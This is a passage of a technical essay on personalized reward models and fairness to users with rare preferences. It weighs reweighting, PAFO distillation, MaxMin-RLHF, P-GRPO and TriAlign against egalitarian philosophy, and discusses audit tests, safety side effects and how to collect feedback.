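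An auditor can also favour the minority without intending to. Averaging the two groups' accuracies gives the minority a weight of 0.5, which is above the break-even point. Reweighting then scores higher, 74.6% to 74.0%, because each minority user counts 5.7 times as much as a majority user.

A high weight may be justified if mistakes harm some people more than others, as in the earlier Pell Grants example. If a wrong prediction did four times as much harm to a minority user as to a majority user, reweighting would reduce the total harm even with everyone's interests counted equally. Accuracy alone isn't enough to determine whether the harms differ, and for simulated users the question has no answer.

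The break-even multiple of 3.7 is also quite uncertain. If the errors in the two models' scores were independent, the minority's gain of 46 comparisons would have a standard error of about 25. A gain one standard error higher or lower would put the multiple at 2.4 or 8.2. The real error is probably smaller, because both models were scored on the same comparisons, but retraining the models could also change the result. An operator should repeat the training several times before basing a decision on this kind of calculation.

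The best choice also depends on which alternatives the operator considers. Compared with P-RLHF, regularization gained 49 comparisons for the majority and lost eight for the minority. Regularization is better than both P-RLHF and reweighting if a minority user counts less than about 4.1 times as much as a majority user, and reweighting is best above that point. Plain P-RLHF is therefore not the best of the three at any weight, although a difference of eight comparisons could easily be chance.

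PAFO makes most of this weighing unnecessary. For both groups, it was right more often than P-RLHF or reweighting. Compared with regularization, it was right on 80 more minority comparisons and 22 fewer majority comparisons, which is worthwhile unless a minority user counts for less than about 0.28 times as much as a majority user. An operator who can run the extra training doesn't need to settle whether a minority user should count 3.7 times as much. It makes sense to look for improvements like this before debating the weights.

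### Who should bear the cost of unusual preferences

Once such improvements run out, serving unusual preferences better leaves other people worse off. Philosophers have long debated a similar problem, which they call expensive tastes. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, imagines a wealthy man drawing up his will. One of his children is blind, another is a playboy with expensive tastes, and a third is a poet with modest needs. If he wants them all to be equally satisfied with their lives, which Dworkin calls equality of welfare, he has to leave more to both the blind child and the playboy than to the poet. Most people would give extra money to the blind child but not to someone who needs champagne to be as happy as others are with beer.

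Dworkin rejects equality of welfare in favor of equality of resources, under which people get equal shares and decide for themselves how to use them. Equal accuracy for every user resembles equality of welfare, while equal training weight is closer to equality of resources. Following Dworkin, one could argue that DSP's minority users got their fair share because they had equal training weight under P-RLHF, and that the 9-point gap gives them no claim to more.

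Cohen (1989), in *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, agrees that equality of welfare is wrong but thinks the important distinction is between choice and luck. He would refuse extra money to Dworkin's character Louis, who has trained himself to need ancient claret and plovers' eggs, because Louis chose to develop these tastes. In Cohen's own example, Paul loves photography but can't afford it, while Fred loves fishing, which is cheap. Paul could afford to fish as easily as Fred, so on Dworkin's view he has no complaint. But Paul hates fishing and can't help it, so Cohen thinks society should subsidize his photography.

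Cohen points out that Paul need not regret loving photography. His bad luck is that it "happens to be expensive". Cohen later made this point central to the theory, as Knight (2009) explains in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*. People may be responsible for having a taste without being responsible for what it costs. Suppose Steve chose to develop a taste for steak when it cost £2, the same as a hamburger, and had no way of knowing that it would later cost £10.

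This describes rare preferences in a personalized system very well. Ben's preference for short answers is hard to learn because few other users share it, even though a short answer takes less computation than a long one. If most users liked short answers, the same preference would not put him at a disadvantage. Ben didn't choose the other users, so on Cohen's view he has a claim to some help.

The obvious objection is that other people lose out, whoever is to blame. Reweighting produced 172 more errors for a majority that hadn't chosen the population either. Another objection is that Cohen's principle has no clear limit. *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* reports Dworkin's reply that views of this kind reduce to ordinary equality of welfare. Knight makes a similar criticism of Cohen's later view, under which people can claim help even with tastes they chose, provided those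 tastes reflect their considered values.

The exception for people like Louis doesn't limit the principle much in practice. Kaplow (2006), in *Choosing Expensive Tastes*, notes that choosing an expensive taste seems irrational, which raises doubts about how often anyone does it. Cultivating a preference because a reward model predicts it badly seems even less rational. If nearly all rare preferences are unchosen, nearly all of them have a claim under Cohen's principle, and the operator still has to decide how strong that claim is. Cohen accepts that other values can limit how far society should pursue equality. The debate therefore gives a reason to count a minority user somewhat more than a majority user, but it doesn't settle whether 3.7 times is too much.

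Not every rare preference deserves extra weight, however. Cohen accepts an argument by the philosopher John Rawls that the pleasure of discriminating against other people shouldn't count when society decides what is fair. A user who wants demeaning jokes about an ethnic group may well have a low support rate and poor per-user accuracy. An operator who gives extra weight to minority users has to exclude such preferences first, and can't do so using accuracy scores.

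One of Dworkin's arguments also weakens the case for the regret rule. He thinks people can reasonably regret not having their fair share of resources, but not missing the life they could have led with an unfairly large share. Regret therefore can't define a fair share, because we have to know what is fair before we can decide which regrets are reasonable. On DSP, the minority's regret is its shortfall from 82.73%, the accuracy of a model adapted to the minority alone and useless for everyone else. The minority has no obvious right to such a model. A better benchmark would be the accuracy the minority could have under a fair division, but the rule was supposed to find that division.

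Gaps caused by dialect are easier to judge, because a dialect isn't a taste. An AAE speaker may want exactly the same answers as everyone else. If the system misreads some of their remarks, they have to work harder for the same result because of a defect in the system. Dworkin's objection to subsidizing expensive tastes doesn't apply, and Cohen would see a disadvantage that the user did nothing to bring about. The case for spending resources on better dialect understanding is therefore stronger than the case for serving every rare preference equally well.

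### Users who withhold their data

Some users could get better predictions by giving more feedback but don't. On Cohen's original view, people who could have avoided a disadvantage have no claim to compensation for it. One of his examples is a person who shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London store, because he can't be bothered to walk to a cheaper street market. A user who never clicks on the better response, although it would take a second and they know it would help, seems to be in much the same position.

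But people have different reasons for giving little feedback. Some don't know that it affects what they get, so they haven't really made a choice. Others may have stopped because the system served them badly from the start. And some withhold their data because they think a company shouldn't store what they say to it.

Cohen's 1989 essay offers little support to people in the last group, because he suggests that someone who gives up welfare for an ideal can't expect others to make up for it. But according to Knight, Cohen later came to think it unreasonable to expect people to abandon tastes that reflect their values, even if they could. Cohen was writing about tastes, but a belief in privacy reflects a person's values at least as much as a love of photography does.

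Withholding data also hurts some users more than others. Suppose Anna and Ben both refuse to give any feedback. Anna shares the majority's taste for long answers, so the default already suits her and she loses nothing. Ben doesn't share that taste, so he keeps getting answers that don't suit him. He is worse off than Anna only because fewer people share his preferences. Even if he is responsible for withholding his data, he isn't responsible for that difference.

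That doesn't mean Ben should have a higher training weight, since he has supplied no comparisons to weight. Reweighting could help him only indirectly, if other people with his tastes have given feedback and the system can tell that he resembles them. A setting for answer length would help him more, and he could use it without sharing his conversation history.

Preference externalities make the question harder, because Ben's silence also affects people like him. Thousands of other users supply much the same information as Anna, so little is lost if she gives no feedback, but Ben is one of the few people whose feedback helps others who want short answers. Since feedback from minority users is worth more to others, it is fairer for the operator to offer them something in return, and to let them refuse, than to hold that they have a special duty to share their data, which would make privacy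 a privilege of people with common tastes.

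## Changing the training to serve underserved users better

An operator who wants to give minority users more weight, or to remove the part of a quality gap that benefits nobody, can change how the system learns its shared parameters. The methods differ mainly in what the operator has to know about users. Some require a group label for every user in the training data, while others only require knowing which comparisons came from the same person.

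### Adding weight or a penalty

Reweighting is the simplest method. The operator labels each user as minority or majority and multiplies the loss on minority comparisons by a constant. In the PAFO paper, Zhao and colleagues tried 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3. The largest of these raises a 15% minority's share of the total training weight only to 18.7%. In the earlier example, five users who cared about citations competed for one direction with 95 who cared about length, and the five users' differences had to be 4.4 times as strong. A multiplier of 1.3 lowers that to 3.8 times, and putting the two groups on equal terms would take a multiplier of 19.

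The published results therefore come from very light reweighting. On DSP, it raised minority accuracy by 3 points and lowered majority accuracy by 2. On PersonalLLM, it beat P-RLHF for both groups, raising minority accuracy from 70.3% to 73.3% and majority accuracy from 89.3% to 90.1%. Zhao and colleagues reported the multiplier with the best majority accuracy among those that reduced inequality, so a heavier weight might help the minority more but hurt the majority more.

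Their regularization method penalizes differences between users' reward distributions. The penalty doesn't depend on whether the predictions are right, which is a weakness. A model can give Anna and Ben equally spread-out rewards and still rank Ben's responses in the wrong order. Regularization raised minority accuracy by one point on PersonalLLM and lowered it by half a point on DSP.

### Training for the worst-off group

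Two methods from 2024 go further and train for whichever group is worst off. In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) proved that a single reward model must fail some groups. The minimum loss to a group is proportional to ε(1 − η), where η is the group's share of the feedback and ε measures how distinctive its preferences are. They also trained a small language model to write film reviews for a majority that wanted positive reviews and a minority that wanted short ones. With a single reward model, the language model wrote very positive reviews and ignored length.

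The remedy doesn't need group labels. The operator only has to know who made each comparison and choose the number of groups. The method fits several reward models by expectation-maximization, which roughly means assigning each user to the model that best predicts their choices, refitting each model on the users assigned to it, and repeating. It then trains one language model to maximize the smallest of the groups' rewards.

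MaxMin-RLHF trains one language model that gives everyone the same responses. Suppose a long answer is worth 10 to Anna's group and 2 to Ben's, a short answer is worth 2 to Anna's and 10 to Ben's, and a medium answer is worth 7 to both. MaxMin-RLHF picks the medium answer, while a personalized system could give each group an answer worth 10. A compromise makes sense when the system can't find out who is asking. The rewards also have to be on a common scale, because a group whose reward model produces small numbers will look worst off whatever answers it gets.

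*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (2024) also trains one model for everyone, but it requires group labels. It minimizes

(1 − χ) × (weighted average of the groups' losses) + χ × (highest group loss).

Setting χ = 0 gives ordinary training with a fixed weight for each group, and with χ = 1 only the group with the highest loss counts. Intermediate values let the operator limit the drop in average quality.

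A high loss doesn't always mean that a group could be served better. In the earlier example where Ben answers carelessly, his average loss is 0.65 and can't fall below 0.63, while Anna's is 0.50 and could fall to 0.20, provided each model's confidence matches its accuracy. Training to reduce the highest loss would still focus on Ben.

### Finding hard-to-learn users by their errors

Meta Reward Modeling, from Cai and colleagues, applies a similar idea to individual users of a personalized model, so it needs no groups. It uses 10% of each user's training comparisons to adapt to that user and the other 90% to check the result. For a Reddit user with 100 comparisons, the model starts from weights shared by all users, uses ten comparisons to take one step towards the user's preferences, and calculates a loss L on the other 90. Training then adjusts the starting weights and the basis rewards to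 make that step work better.

Users who still have a high loss after adapting count for more. A user's loss is multiplied by

σ((L − τ)/γ),

where τ is the median loss among the users in the current batch and γ is 0.5. A user whose loss is 0.2 above the median then gets about 1.5 times the weight of a user 0.2 below it. (The published formula for L adds up a user's errors instead of averaging them. Anyone who implements it that way will treat people with long histories as hard to learn.)

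The extra emphasis made little difference. When Cai and colleagues removed it, accuracy for the worst-served tenth fell from 37.9% to 37.5% among users in the training data and from 37.9% to 37.2% among new users. These changes are no larger than the typical variation between runs with different splits of the data. Removing the training of the starting weights lowered accuracy for the same users by about 2 percentage points.

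Cai and colleagues describe hard-to-learn users as those with "unique or inconsistent feedback", but a high loss could come from either. When they concentrated training on the hardest 10% of users instead of the hardest half, accuracy fell both on average and for the worst-served users. We would expect this if many of the hardest users answer inconsistently, but the small batches may also explain it. Each batch had only eight users, so the "hardest 10%" was at most one person, determined largely by chance.

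### Comparing a response with what is usual for a group

Even with a good reward model, training the language model can favour the majority. *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment* (Wang, Peters and colleagues, 2026) modifies a common training method called GRPO. In GRPO, the language model writes several responses to a prompt for one user, and a reward function scores this set of responses, called a "group". Training then makes responses that score above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

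Their version, P-GRPO, compares each response with the rewards that are usual for the user's preference group. If R is the reward of a response, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of all rewards so far for that preference group, the training signal is

(R − μ) / σ.

Suppose responses for Ben's group usually score 0.30, with a standard deviation of 0.10, and three responses to a new prompt score 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. GRPO discourages the first because it is below the set's average of 0.40. P-GRPO encourages all three, with signals of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5, because all are above the group's usual 0.30. The drawback is that P-GRPO, unlike GRPO, doesn't adjust for the prompt's difficulty, so it could also encourage a careless answer that scores above the group's average only because the prompt was easy.

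Wang and colleagues motivate P-GRPO with three groups whose responses pass a yes-or-no test 90%, 10% and 50% of the time. Under GRPO, the average size of the training signal is 0.6, 0.6 and 1.0, so the 50% group has the most influence. P-GRPO's formula gives the same three numbers at these pass rates because both methods divide by the same standard deviation, although they write that it corrects the imbalance. The benefit comes from sets of responses that all get the same score, which give P-GRPO a signal but give GRPO none. With eight responses per prompt, such sets occur at least 43% of the time for the 90% and 10% groups and less than 1% of the time for the 50% group.

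In the main experiment, an 8-billion-parameter language model had to pick from a short list the film that a MovieLens user watched next.

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 |
| P-GRPO, half of the labels random | 74.3% | 12.0 |
| P-GRPO, three quarters random | 73.9% | 18.7 |
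| P-GRPO, all labels random | 72.0% | 18.4 |

P-GRPO raised average accuracy by 3.8 points but narrowed the gap by only 1.2 points, so most of the benefit wasn't specific to the worst-served users. VPL was nearly as accurate on average but almost doubled the gap. Elsewhere in the paper, P-GRPO leads GRPO by 2 points when there are four films to choose from.

P-GRPO needs a group label for every training example, and the rows with random labels show the effect of poor labels. With half of them random, the method kept about two thirds of its gain. With three quarters random, the gap was much wider than if the operator had done nothing. Average accuracy was still 2 points above GRPO's, so an operator who looked only at the average would think the method had worked.

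Group labels can also be systematically wrong. Wang and colleagues sorted MovieLens users into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation, so a user whose tastes are unusual for their age and job is compared with the wrong people. For Goodreads book reviews, the label was the review's star rating, so the same reader could belong to different groups for different reviews.

### How PAFO trains specialists and combines them

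PAFO also requires group labels, but only during training. It works in four steps.

1. Train a personalized reward model on everyone's comparisons. The majority dominates this training, so the result serves as the majority's specialist. In the experiments it is P-RLHF.
2. Copy that model and continue training it on the minority's comparisons alone, which produces a minority specialist.
3. For each comparison in the full dataset, look up the user's group and have that group's specialist score both responses. The margin is the score of the response the user chose minus the score of the other. Zhao and colleagues call this arrangement a conditional teacher.
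4. Train one final model, the student, on all comparisons to reproduce these margins. The student starts as a copy of the minority specialist and never receives the group label.

Training one model to imitate another is known as distillation. The student's objective combines it with the ordinary loss:

α × (Bradley-Terry loss) + (1 − α) × (mismatch between σ(teacher's margin) and σ(student's margin)).

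The two parts can conflict. Suppose Ben clicks on a long answer by mistake, and the specialist for his group gives that choice a margin of −2, or a 12% chance. The Bradley-Terry loss pushes the student towards predicting the click with certainty, while distillation pushes it towards 12%. Distillation therefore protects the student from learning Ben's mistake. But if Ben sincerely disagrees with his group about this prompt, distillation teaches the student to discount what he wants. Minority accuracy was highest at an intermediate value of α, while majority accuracy hardly depended on α.

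In one DSP example, a user with literary tastes prefers a rhyming answer about job hunting to a plain one. P-RLHF gave the rhyming answer a margin of −3.77, which corresponds to a 2% chance that this user would choose it. PAFO gave it a margin of 0.66, which corresponds to a 66% chance.

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the method to find out which ones matter. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

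| Model | PersonalLLM minority | PersonalLLM majority | DSP minority | DSP majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-RLHF (step 1) | 70.33 | 89.29 | 69.67 | 78.40 |
| Minority specialist (step 2) | 86.67 | 74.47 | 82.73 | 49.41 |
| Student with P-RLHF as the only teacher | 71.33 | 90.29 | 69.60 | 78.85 |
| Ordinary training instead of distillation | 73.67 | 89.53 | 67.40 | 77.84 |
| PAFO | 75.00 | 91.06 | 74.47 | 78.72 |

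With P-RLHF as the only teacher, minority accuracy fell back almost to where it started, so the minority needs its own teacher. Distillation mattered a lot on DSP, where ordinary training left the minority 7 points worse off than PAFO did. It mattered less on PersonalLLM, where ordinary training from the minority specialist achieved 3.3 points of PAFO's 4.7-point gain for the minority.

### Which models PAFO improves on

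Zhao and colleagues present PAFO as a Pareto improvement. They offer a proof that distillation moves the student in a direction that helps every group, but the proof assumes that, on every comparison, each specialist gives the user's actual choice at least as high a probability as the student does. A specialist is only better on average, so the support for the claim has to come from the experiments.

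Whether it holds depends on the baseline. The table shows how many more comparisons PAFO predicted correctly than each of four other models.

| Compared with | PersonalLLM minority (of 300) | PersonalLLM majority (of 1,700) | DSP minority (of 1,500) | DSP majority (of 8,500) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No personalization | +55 | +54 | +645 | −4 |
| P-RLHF | +14 | +30 | +72 | +27 |
| Regularization | +11 | +17 | +80 | −22 |
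| Reweighting | +5 | +16 | +26 | +199 |

PAFO did better than all four models for both groups on PersonalLLM. Its only losses were for the DSP majority, and they were small enough to be due to chance.

Chance could explain some of the gains too. If the errors of PAFO and P-RLHF were independent, the differences between their results would have standard errors of about 11, 17, 25 and 53 comparisons, in column order. The gain for the DSP minority is nearly three standard errors, which is hard to attribute to chance. The gain for the DSP majority is only half a standard error, so the safest reading is that PAFO helped the minority without visibly hurting the majority. On PersonalLLM, PAFO beat simple reweighting by only five minority comparisons out of 300, which is weak evidence that the extra training was worthwhile there.

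On PersonalLLM, the gap between the groups shrank from 19 points to 16, and the slope of accuracy on support rate fell by about a fifth. On DSP, the gap fell by half, from 8.7 points to 4.2. Users with rare preferences were still at a disadvantage, and results for one of DSP's five styles could have worsened without this showing in the group averages.

### Keeping the specialists

The minority specialist predicted 86.67% of the minority's choices on PersonalLLM, so serving one model to everyone still lowers accuracy for the minority by about 12 percentage points. On DSP, the drop is about 8 points.

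Zhao and colleagues could have given each test user the specialist for their group. Operators who use only one model usually do so because they don't know which group a user belongs to, but PAFO's test users were the same people whose comparisons it had trained on, and the researchers had already assigned each of them to a group. With specialists, accuracy on PersonalLLM would have been 86.67% for the minority and 89.29% for the majority, and on DSP it would have been 82.73% and 78.40%. Average accuracy would have been slightly higher than PAFO's on both datasets. The majority would do no worse than under P-RLHF, because they would keep using it. Storing the specialists would take little extra space, since they differ only in a small set of weights added to a common language model.

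PAFO makes more sense for new users, whose group the operator has to guess. A majority user who is wrongly given the minority specialist loses 15 points on PersonalLLM and 29 on DSP. If mistakes were equally likely in both groups, the operator would have to assign 98% of PersonalLLM users and 96% of DSP users correctly to match PAFO's average. However, PAFO could be less accurate for new users, because they have no trained embedding.

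A reasonable compromise would be to use PAFO by default and switch a user to the minority specialist once that specialist has clearly predicted the user's choices better than PAFO has. The operator would have to set aside some of the user's comparisons for this test.

In a real product, the group labels may be the hardest part to obtain. Zhao and colleagues knew every simulated user's preferences, but an operator would have to estimate each user's group from sparse data, and the estimates would be worst for the users with the fewest comparisons.

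### How the failures appear in an audit

The table lists three ways these methods can go wrong, all of which an overall accuracy score can miss. For each one, it gives the signs an auditor would see and a test that would confirm the failure.

| Failure | What the auditor would find | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Extra weight goes to people who answer inconsistently | Their training loss falls, but their held-out accuracy doesn't, and other users' accuracy may drop | Ask them some questions twice to estimate the best achievable accuracy |
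| Group labels don't match preferences | The average improves, but the gap by support rate stays the same or widens | Retrain with shuffled labels and check whether the gain disappears |
| Users near a boundary are in the wrong group | Group averages look good, but accuracy dips for users who fit two groups about equally well | Score these users with both specialists |

To decide whether inconsistent users need more training weight, an auditor should look at their shortfall from their accuracy ceiling instead of their accuracy. Most people won't answer enough repeated questions for the auditor to estimate their individual ceilings, but the auditor can estimate a single ceiling for the whole group of users to whom the method gives extra weight.

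Splitting users into two groups creates a problem at the boundary when the differences between them are gradual. On PersonalLLM, the 15 users with the lowest support rates learned from the minority specialist, while the user with the 16th-lowest rate learned from the majority specialist. Since many of these simulated users are near-copies of one another, the cut-off probably separated some with almost identical tastes. Zhao and colleagues found that PAFO still beat P-RLHF for both groups when they put 10% or 20% of users in the minority. Those averages are reassuring, but they could hide a loss for the few users near the cut-off.

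Wang and colleagues also warn that users at the boundary of a cluster may get worse personalization. To test this, they made the styles of fictional music reviewers more and more alike, and P-GRPO's average reward fell from 0.66 to 0.61. They interpret this as P-GRPO safely reverting to ordinary GRPO when groups overlap, but they report no GRPO result for the same reviewers, so this interpretation is unconfirmed.

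The number of groups also needs checking. On MovieLens, the gap between the best- and worst-served clusters was smallest with 20 clusters, at 6.9 points, and reached 26.9 points with 50. Very small clusters give P-GRPO too few rewards to estimate the usual reward in each cluster. Their accuracy scores are also noisier, which would widen the measured gap even if users were equally well served. An auditor should therefore use the same groups to evaluate every version of the system.

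### Side effects on safety and factual accuracy

Training that improves preference predictions can damage other abilities. Dong and colleagues took a reward model that was already good at judging safety and reasoning, and trained it further on individual users' comparisons. Its performance on RewardBench, which includes tests of both abilities, fell by up to 20%. The losses were large for PersonalLLM and P-SOUPS users, who often disagree with one another, and close to zero for the annotators of Reddit summaries, who mostly agree.

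PAFO's specialists go through similar training on a narrow set of comparisons, and its student learns to reproduce their judgments, including any that have become less safe. Minority users could face the larger risk, because their specialist moves further from the original model. Zhao and colleagues tested only how well PAFO predicts preferences, so nobody knows whether its gains come with a loss of safety. An operator should run safety tests using the user-specific parts for real users from each group, since an average over all users could hide a decline for a few.

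After P-GRPO training, Wang and colleagues tested the models' general knowledge with MMLU, a multiple-choice test. The 8-billion-parameter model's score changed by at most 0.06 percentage points, and a smaller model's fell by up to 0.6. These results are encouraging, but MMLU doesn't test safety, and the scores aren't broken down by user.

Factual accuracy can differ between users too. *When Personalization Misleads* (2026) reports that personalization can make a model's answers less factual and reinforce a user's mistaken beliefs. Its benchmark, PFQABench, tests factual accuracy and personalization together.

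Nguyen, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *TriAlign*, measured the inequality directly by asking a small chatbot the same objective questions on behalf of 7,500 personas. A language model invented the personas from 75 social groups, defined by attributes such as age, gender and social class. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, the chatbot averaged 47.7% over all groups and 40.9% for the worst-served one. Ordinary fine-tuning on good example answers lowered these figures to 39.4% and 26.7%. It also improved the score for matching users' preferences from 0.17 to 0.22, so someone auditing only preferences would have considered the fine-tuning a success.

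Before any training, describing the persona's preferred style in the prompt cut the average score on these problems from 47.7% to 32.8%. The PersonaMem-v2 experiments showed that an assistant is more likely to follow preferences when they are stated openly, but stating them may also lead to fewer correct answers.

TriAlign, the remedy by Nguyen and colleagues, has eight simulated users from different groups answer each question over several rounds, with feedback on where their answers disagree. It rewards each answer for being correct and for suiting the user, and penalizes it for differing in correctness from the average of the eight. The training objective also adds the logarithm of each group's total reward, which gives extra weight to groups whose total is low.

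The penalty applies to correct answers as well as wrong ones. If only one of the eight answers is right, its reward for correctness is 1 − 0.875λ, where λ is the penalty's strength, and the reward for each wrong answer is −0.125λ. With λ above 1.33, the right answer would get a lower reward than the wrong ones, and training would favour making everyone equally wrong, so λ should stay well below that level.

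In the published results, TriAlign raised both figures on the contest problems, the average to 51.1% and the worst-served group's to 46.7%. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, with preferences stated in the prompt, the worst-served group was 7.4 points below average after TriAlign and 3.3 points below after ordinary fine-tuning. But accuracy for that group was higher with TriAlign (75.7%) than with ordinary fine-tuning (72.9%), so choosing the method with the smaller gap would have left the group worse off.

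It is uncertain how large these differences are for real people. The contest has only 30 problems, so each is worth more than 3 points, and the personas may reflect a language model's stereotypes more than real users. An operator could get better evidence by asking the system a few hundred factual questions with real users' profiles attached, before and after any change in training. The correct answers are the same for everyone, so this test needs no new feedback from users.

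## Collecting feedback and setting the default

Changes in training can only make better use of the comparisons an operator already has. To learn more about underserved users, the operator has to collect new feedback and, until it arrives, choose what the system shows those users by default.

### Where to spend new comparisons

In the earlier shrinkage example, the prior is worth k = 20 comparisons. Once a user has given n comparisons, the share of the original uncertainty about that user's taste (measured as a variance) that remains is

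k / (k + n) = 20 / (20 + n).

Suppose an operator can pay for ten more comparisons. If they come from a new user, the remaining share falls by 0.333, from 1 to 0.667. If they come from someone who has already given 100, it falls by 0.013, from 0.167 to 0.154. The reduction is 26 times as large for the new user. When all comparisons cost the same and all users are equally consistent, total uncertainty is lowest if everyone has given the same number, so the equal allocation is also the most efficient.

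The most efficient division of the budget leaves users with unequal uncertainty when some cost more to reach than others. After n comparisons from a user, one more reduces the uncertainty by about k/(k + n)², so the most efficient division makes k + n inversely proportional to the square root of the cost per comparison. Suppose k is 20, Ben's comparisons cost four times as much as Anna's, and the budget would buy 140 of hers. The most efficient plan is to collect 60 from Anna and 20 from Ben, which leaves 25% of the uncertainty about her and 50% of the uncertainty about him, an average of 37.5%. Collecting 28 from each leaves 41.7% for both. If Ben's comparisons cost sixteen times as much, an efficient operator would ask him for nothing until Anna had given 60.

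Less consistent users have a larger k because each of their answers contains less information. With k = 45, the first ten comparisons reduce uncertainty by 0.18, compared with 0.33 for the consistent user, so an operator who can collect only a few comparisons would start with the consistent user. Once both have given 30, the next comparison reduces uncertainty more if it comes from the inconsistent user. With 130 comparisons to divide, average uncertainty is lowest when the consistent user gives 58 and the inconsistent user gives 72, which leaves their uncertainty at 26% and 38%. Splitting them 40 and 90 leaves both users at 33% and raises the average by only about one point.

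*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes methods that send questions to the annotators whose expertise should help most. Many of these methods assume that a person is equally reliable in every context. If a method also assumes that everyone has the same tastes, it will wrongly rate a user who consistently wants the opposite of the majority as unreliable and stop sending them questions.

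Lower uncertainty also doesn't always change what a user gets. If an operator splits 1,000 comparisons equally among 100 new users, each gets ten, but Ben needs 17 before he gets short answers. The operator could instead give everyone three comparisons, then divide the remaining 700 among users who picked the short answer at least twice. That is enough to bring 50 of them to 17. A user who picks the long answer 90% of the time has only about a 3% chance of being included in this group.

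### Whom to recruit

New feedback also improves the parameters that all users share, and some users' feedback improves them more than others'. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) studies models in which each user's reward is a weighted sum of shared features, as in LoRe. It measures failure by regret, the reward a user loses when the model's top-ranked response isn't the user's favourite.

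Kang proves that the growth of total regret depends on whether the users' weights together span every direction in the shared features that can change which response is best. If they do, the total regret of a simple learner that keeps refitting its model and favouring high-scoring responses stays below a fixed limit. If they don't, the total regret of every learner in a broad class grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of interactions.

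An error in a shared feature changes a user's predicted reward in proportion to that user's weight on the feature. If nobody in the data cares about citations, the comparisons don't reveal whether the model has learned to recognize citations. The theorem covers a fixed set of users, but Kang relates it to a condition in transfer learning, where the training tasks must cover the directions that later tasks need. A new user who cares about citations is like one of those later tasks.

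Demographic variety need not provide this kind of diversity, because the condition depends only on preferences (Kang doesn't discuss demographics). Twenty people from one town who differ in how long they like their answers and whether they care about citations span two directions, one more than a thousand people from fifty countries who differ only in the length they like. Survey data suggest that demographic variety and variety in preferences often don't match. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reports that among Americans, political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles and 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks, so recruiting by political quotas leaves most of the variation in both to chance.

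Quotas are still useful when nobody knows which preferences are missing. But an operator with some data could recruit more directly, by looking for people whose choices the current model mispredicts and who give the same answers when asked again.

The theorem's guarantee is weaker than it may seem. Even a population without enough diversity produces costly mistakes more and more rarely, because total regret grows only logarithmically, and the logarithm of a million is just twice that of a thousand. Where the condition holds, Kang's limit on total regret grows roughly with the inverse square of how much an error shows up in the average loss, so a direction that only a handful of people care about may take very long to learn. The model also needs enough capacity. In the earlier example it had only one direction, which went to the 95 users who cared about length. Kang's main simulations, with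 10 to 100 artificial users, show mistakes dying out as predicted, but they don't include a population that fails the condition.

### Three responses instead of two

The number of responses users choose from also matters. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that choices among three responses can reveal users' hidden types in cases where choices between two can't. An example with one choice per user shows why.

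Suppose half of the users give a long, a medium and a short answer rewards of 2, 0 and −2, and the other half give them −2, 0 and 2. Between the long and medium answers, the first half picks the long one 88% of the time and the second half 12%, which averages to 50%. Every other pair also averages to 50%, so pooled pairwise choices can't distinguish these users from users who don't care about length. If each user instead picks a favourite from all three, the long and short answers each get 44% of the choices and the medium one gets 12%, whereas indifferent users would pick each answer a third of the time.

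When users pick their favorite of three or more responses, their choices determine the whole distribution of preferences, and users don't have to rank the responses they reject. This result, which Chidambaram and colleagues take from econometrics, assumes that rewards are a weighted sum of known features and that the responses vary enough in all of those features. It also assumes that what a user sees doesn't depend on the user's type, which isn't true when people write their own prompts, as PRISM participants did.

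In a test with simulated personalities, 30% of users had one set of traits, 30% had the exact opposite set and 40% had a third set. Each user made a single choice. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions.

| Training | First type | Opposite type | Third type |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2 | 51.2 | 66.6 |
| Types inferred from pairs | 51.5 | 55.0 | 65.1 |
| Types inferred from threes | 58.4 | 58.4 | 63.4 |
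| True types known | 76.0 | 77.3 | 71.0 |

Having users choose from three responses helped the two opposed types of user and slightly hurt the third type. Accuracy for the opposed types was still more than 17 points below what is possible when the types are known. Reading a third response also takes users longer.

An operator who records which answers come from the same person can also repeat questions, as described earlier, or ask varied ones. Chidambaram and colleagues show that enough varied pairs from one user identify that user's preferences, but the number of pairs needed grows with the number of features. Collecting enough pairs is impractical for the 4,096 features RBD uses to describe a response, but much more realistic for ten shared basis rewards.

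Some apparent disagreement may come from forcing people to choose when they have no preference. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) examines whether disagreement arises this way or reflects lasting differences between people. A "no preference" button would help separate the two.

### Simulated users as a substitute

*FSPO* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) provides the most encouraging evidence for replacing people with simulations. The method uses over a million artificial preferences to train a language model to read a few of a user's comparisons and write responses that suit the user. For general questions, language models invented 1,500 personas from combinations of age, location and gender, and judged responses on the personas' behalf.

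Singh and colleagues tested FSPO, which they had trained on simulated preferences, with 50 real people and 11 questions. Participants preferred its responses to the original model's 68% of the time, and to those of a model trained on the same data without personalization 72% of the time. Simulated preferences can therefore teach a model something useful about real users. The advantage over the original model was smaller than with simulated users, for whom an AI judge preferred FSPO 83% of the time. The study also didn't show participants responses based on someone else's comparisons, so part of the benefit may not come from matching each person's own preferences.

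However, the way Singh and colleagues built their data makes it a poor source on minority users. They regenerated data when users disagreed too much with each other, because the method learns best when users overlap. That step tends to remove the users with low support rates. They also added details to each persona until its choices were clear. The personas went from being about as decided as someone who picks one response 66% of the time to about as decided as someone who picks it 97% of the time. Few real people are so consistent. To avoid amplifying biases, they left out questions about values, on which minorities may differ most.

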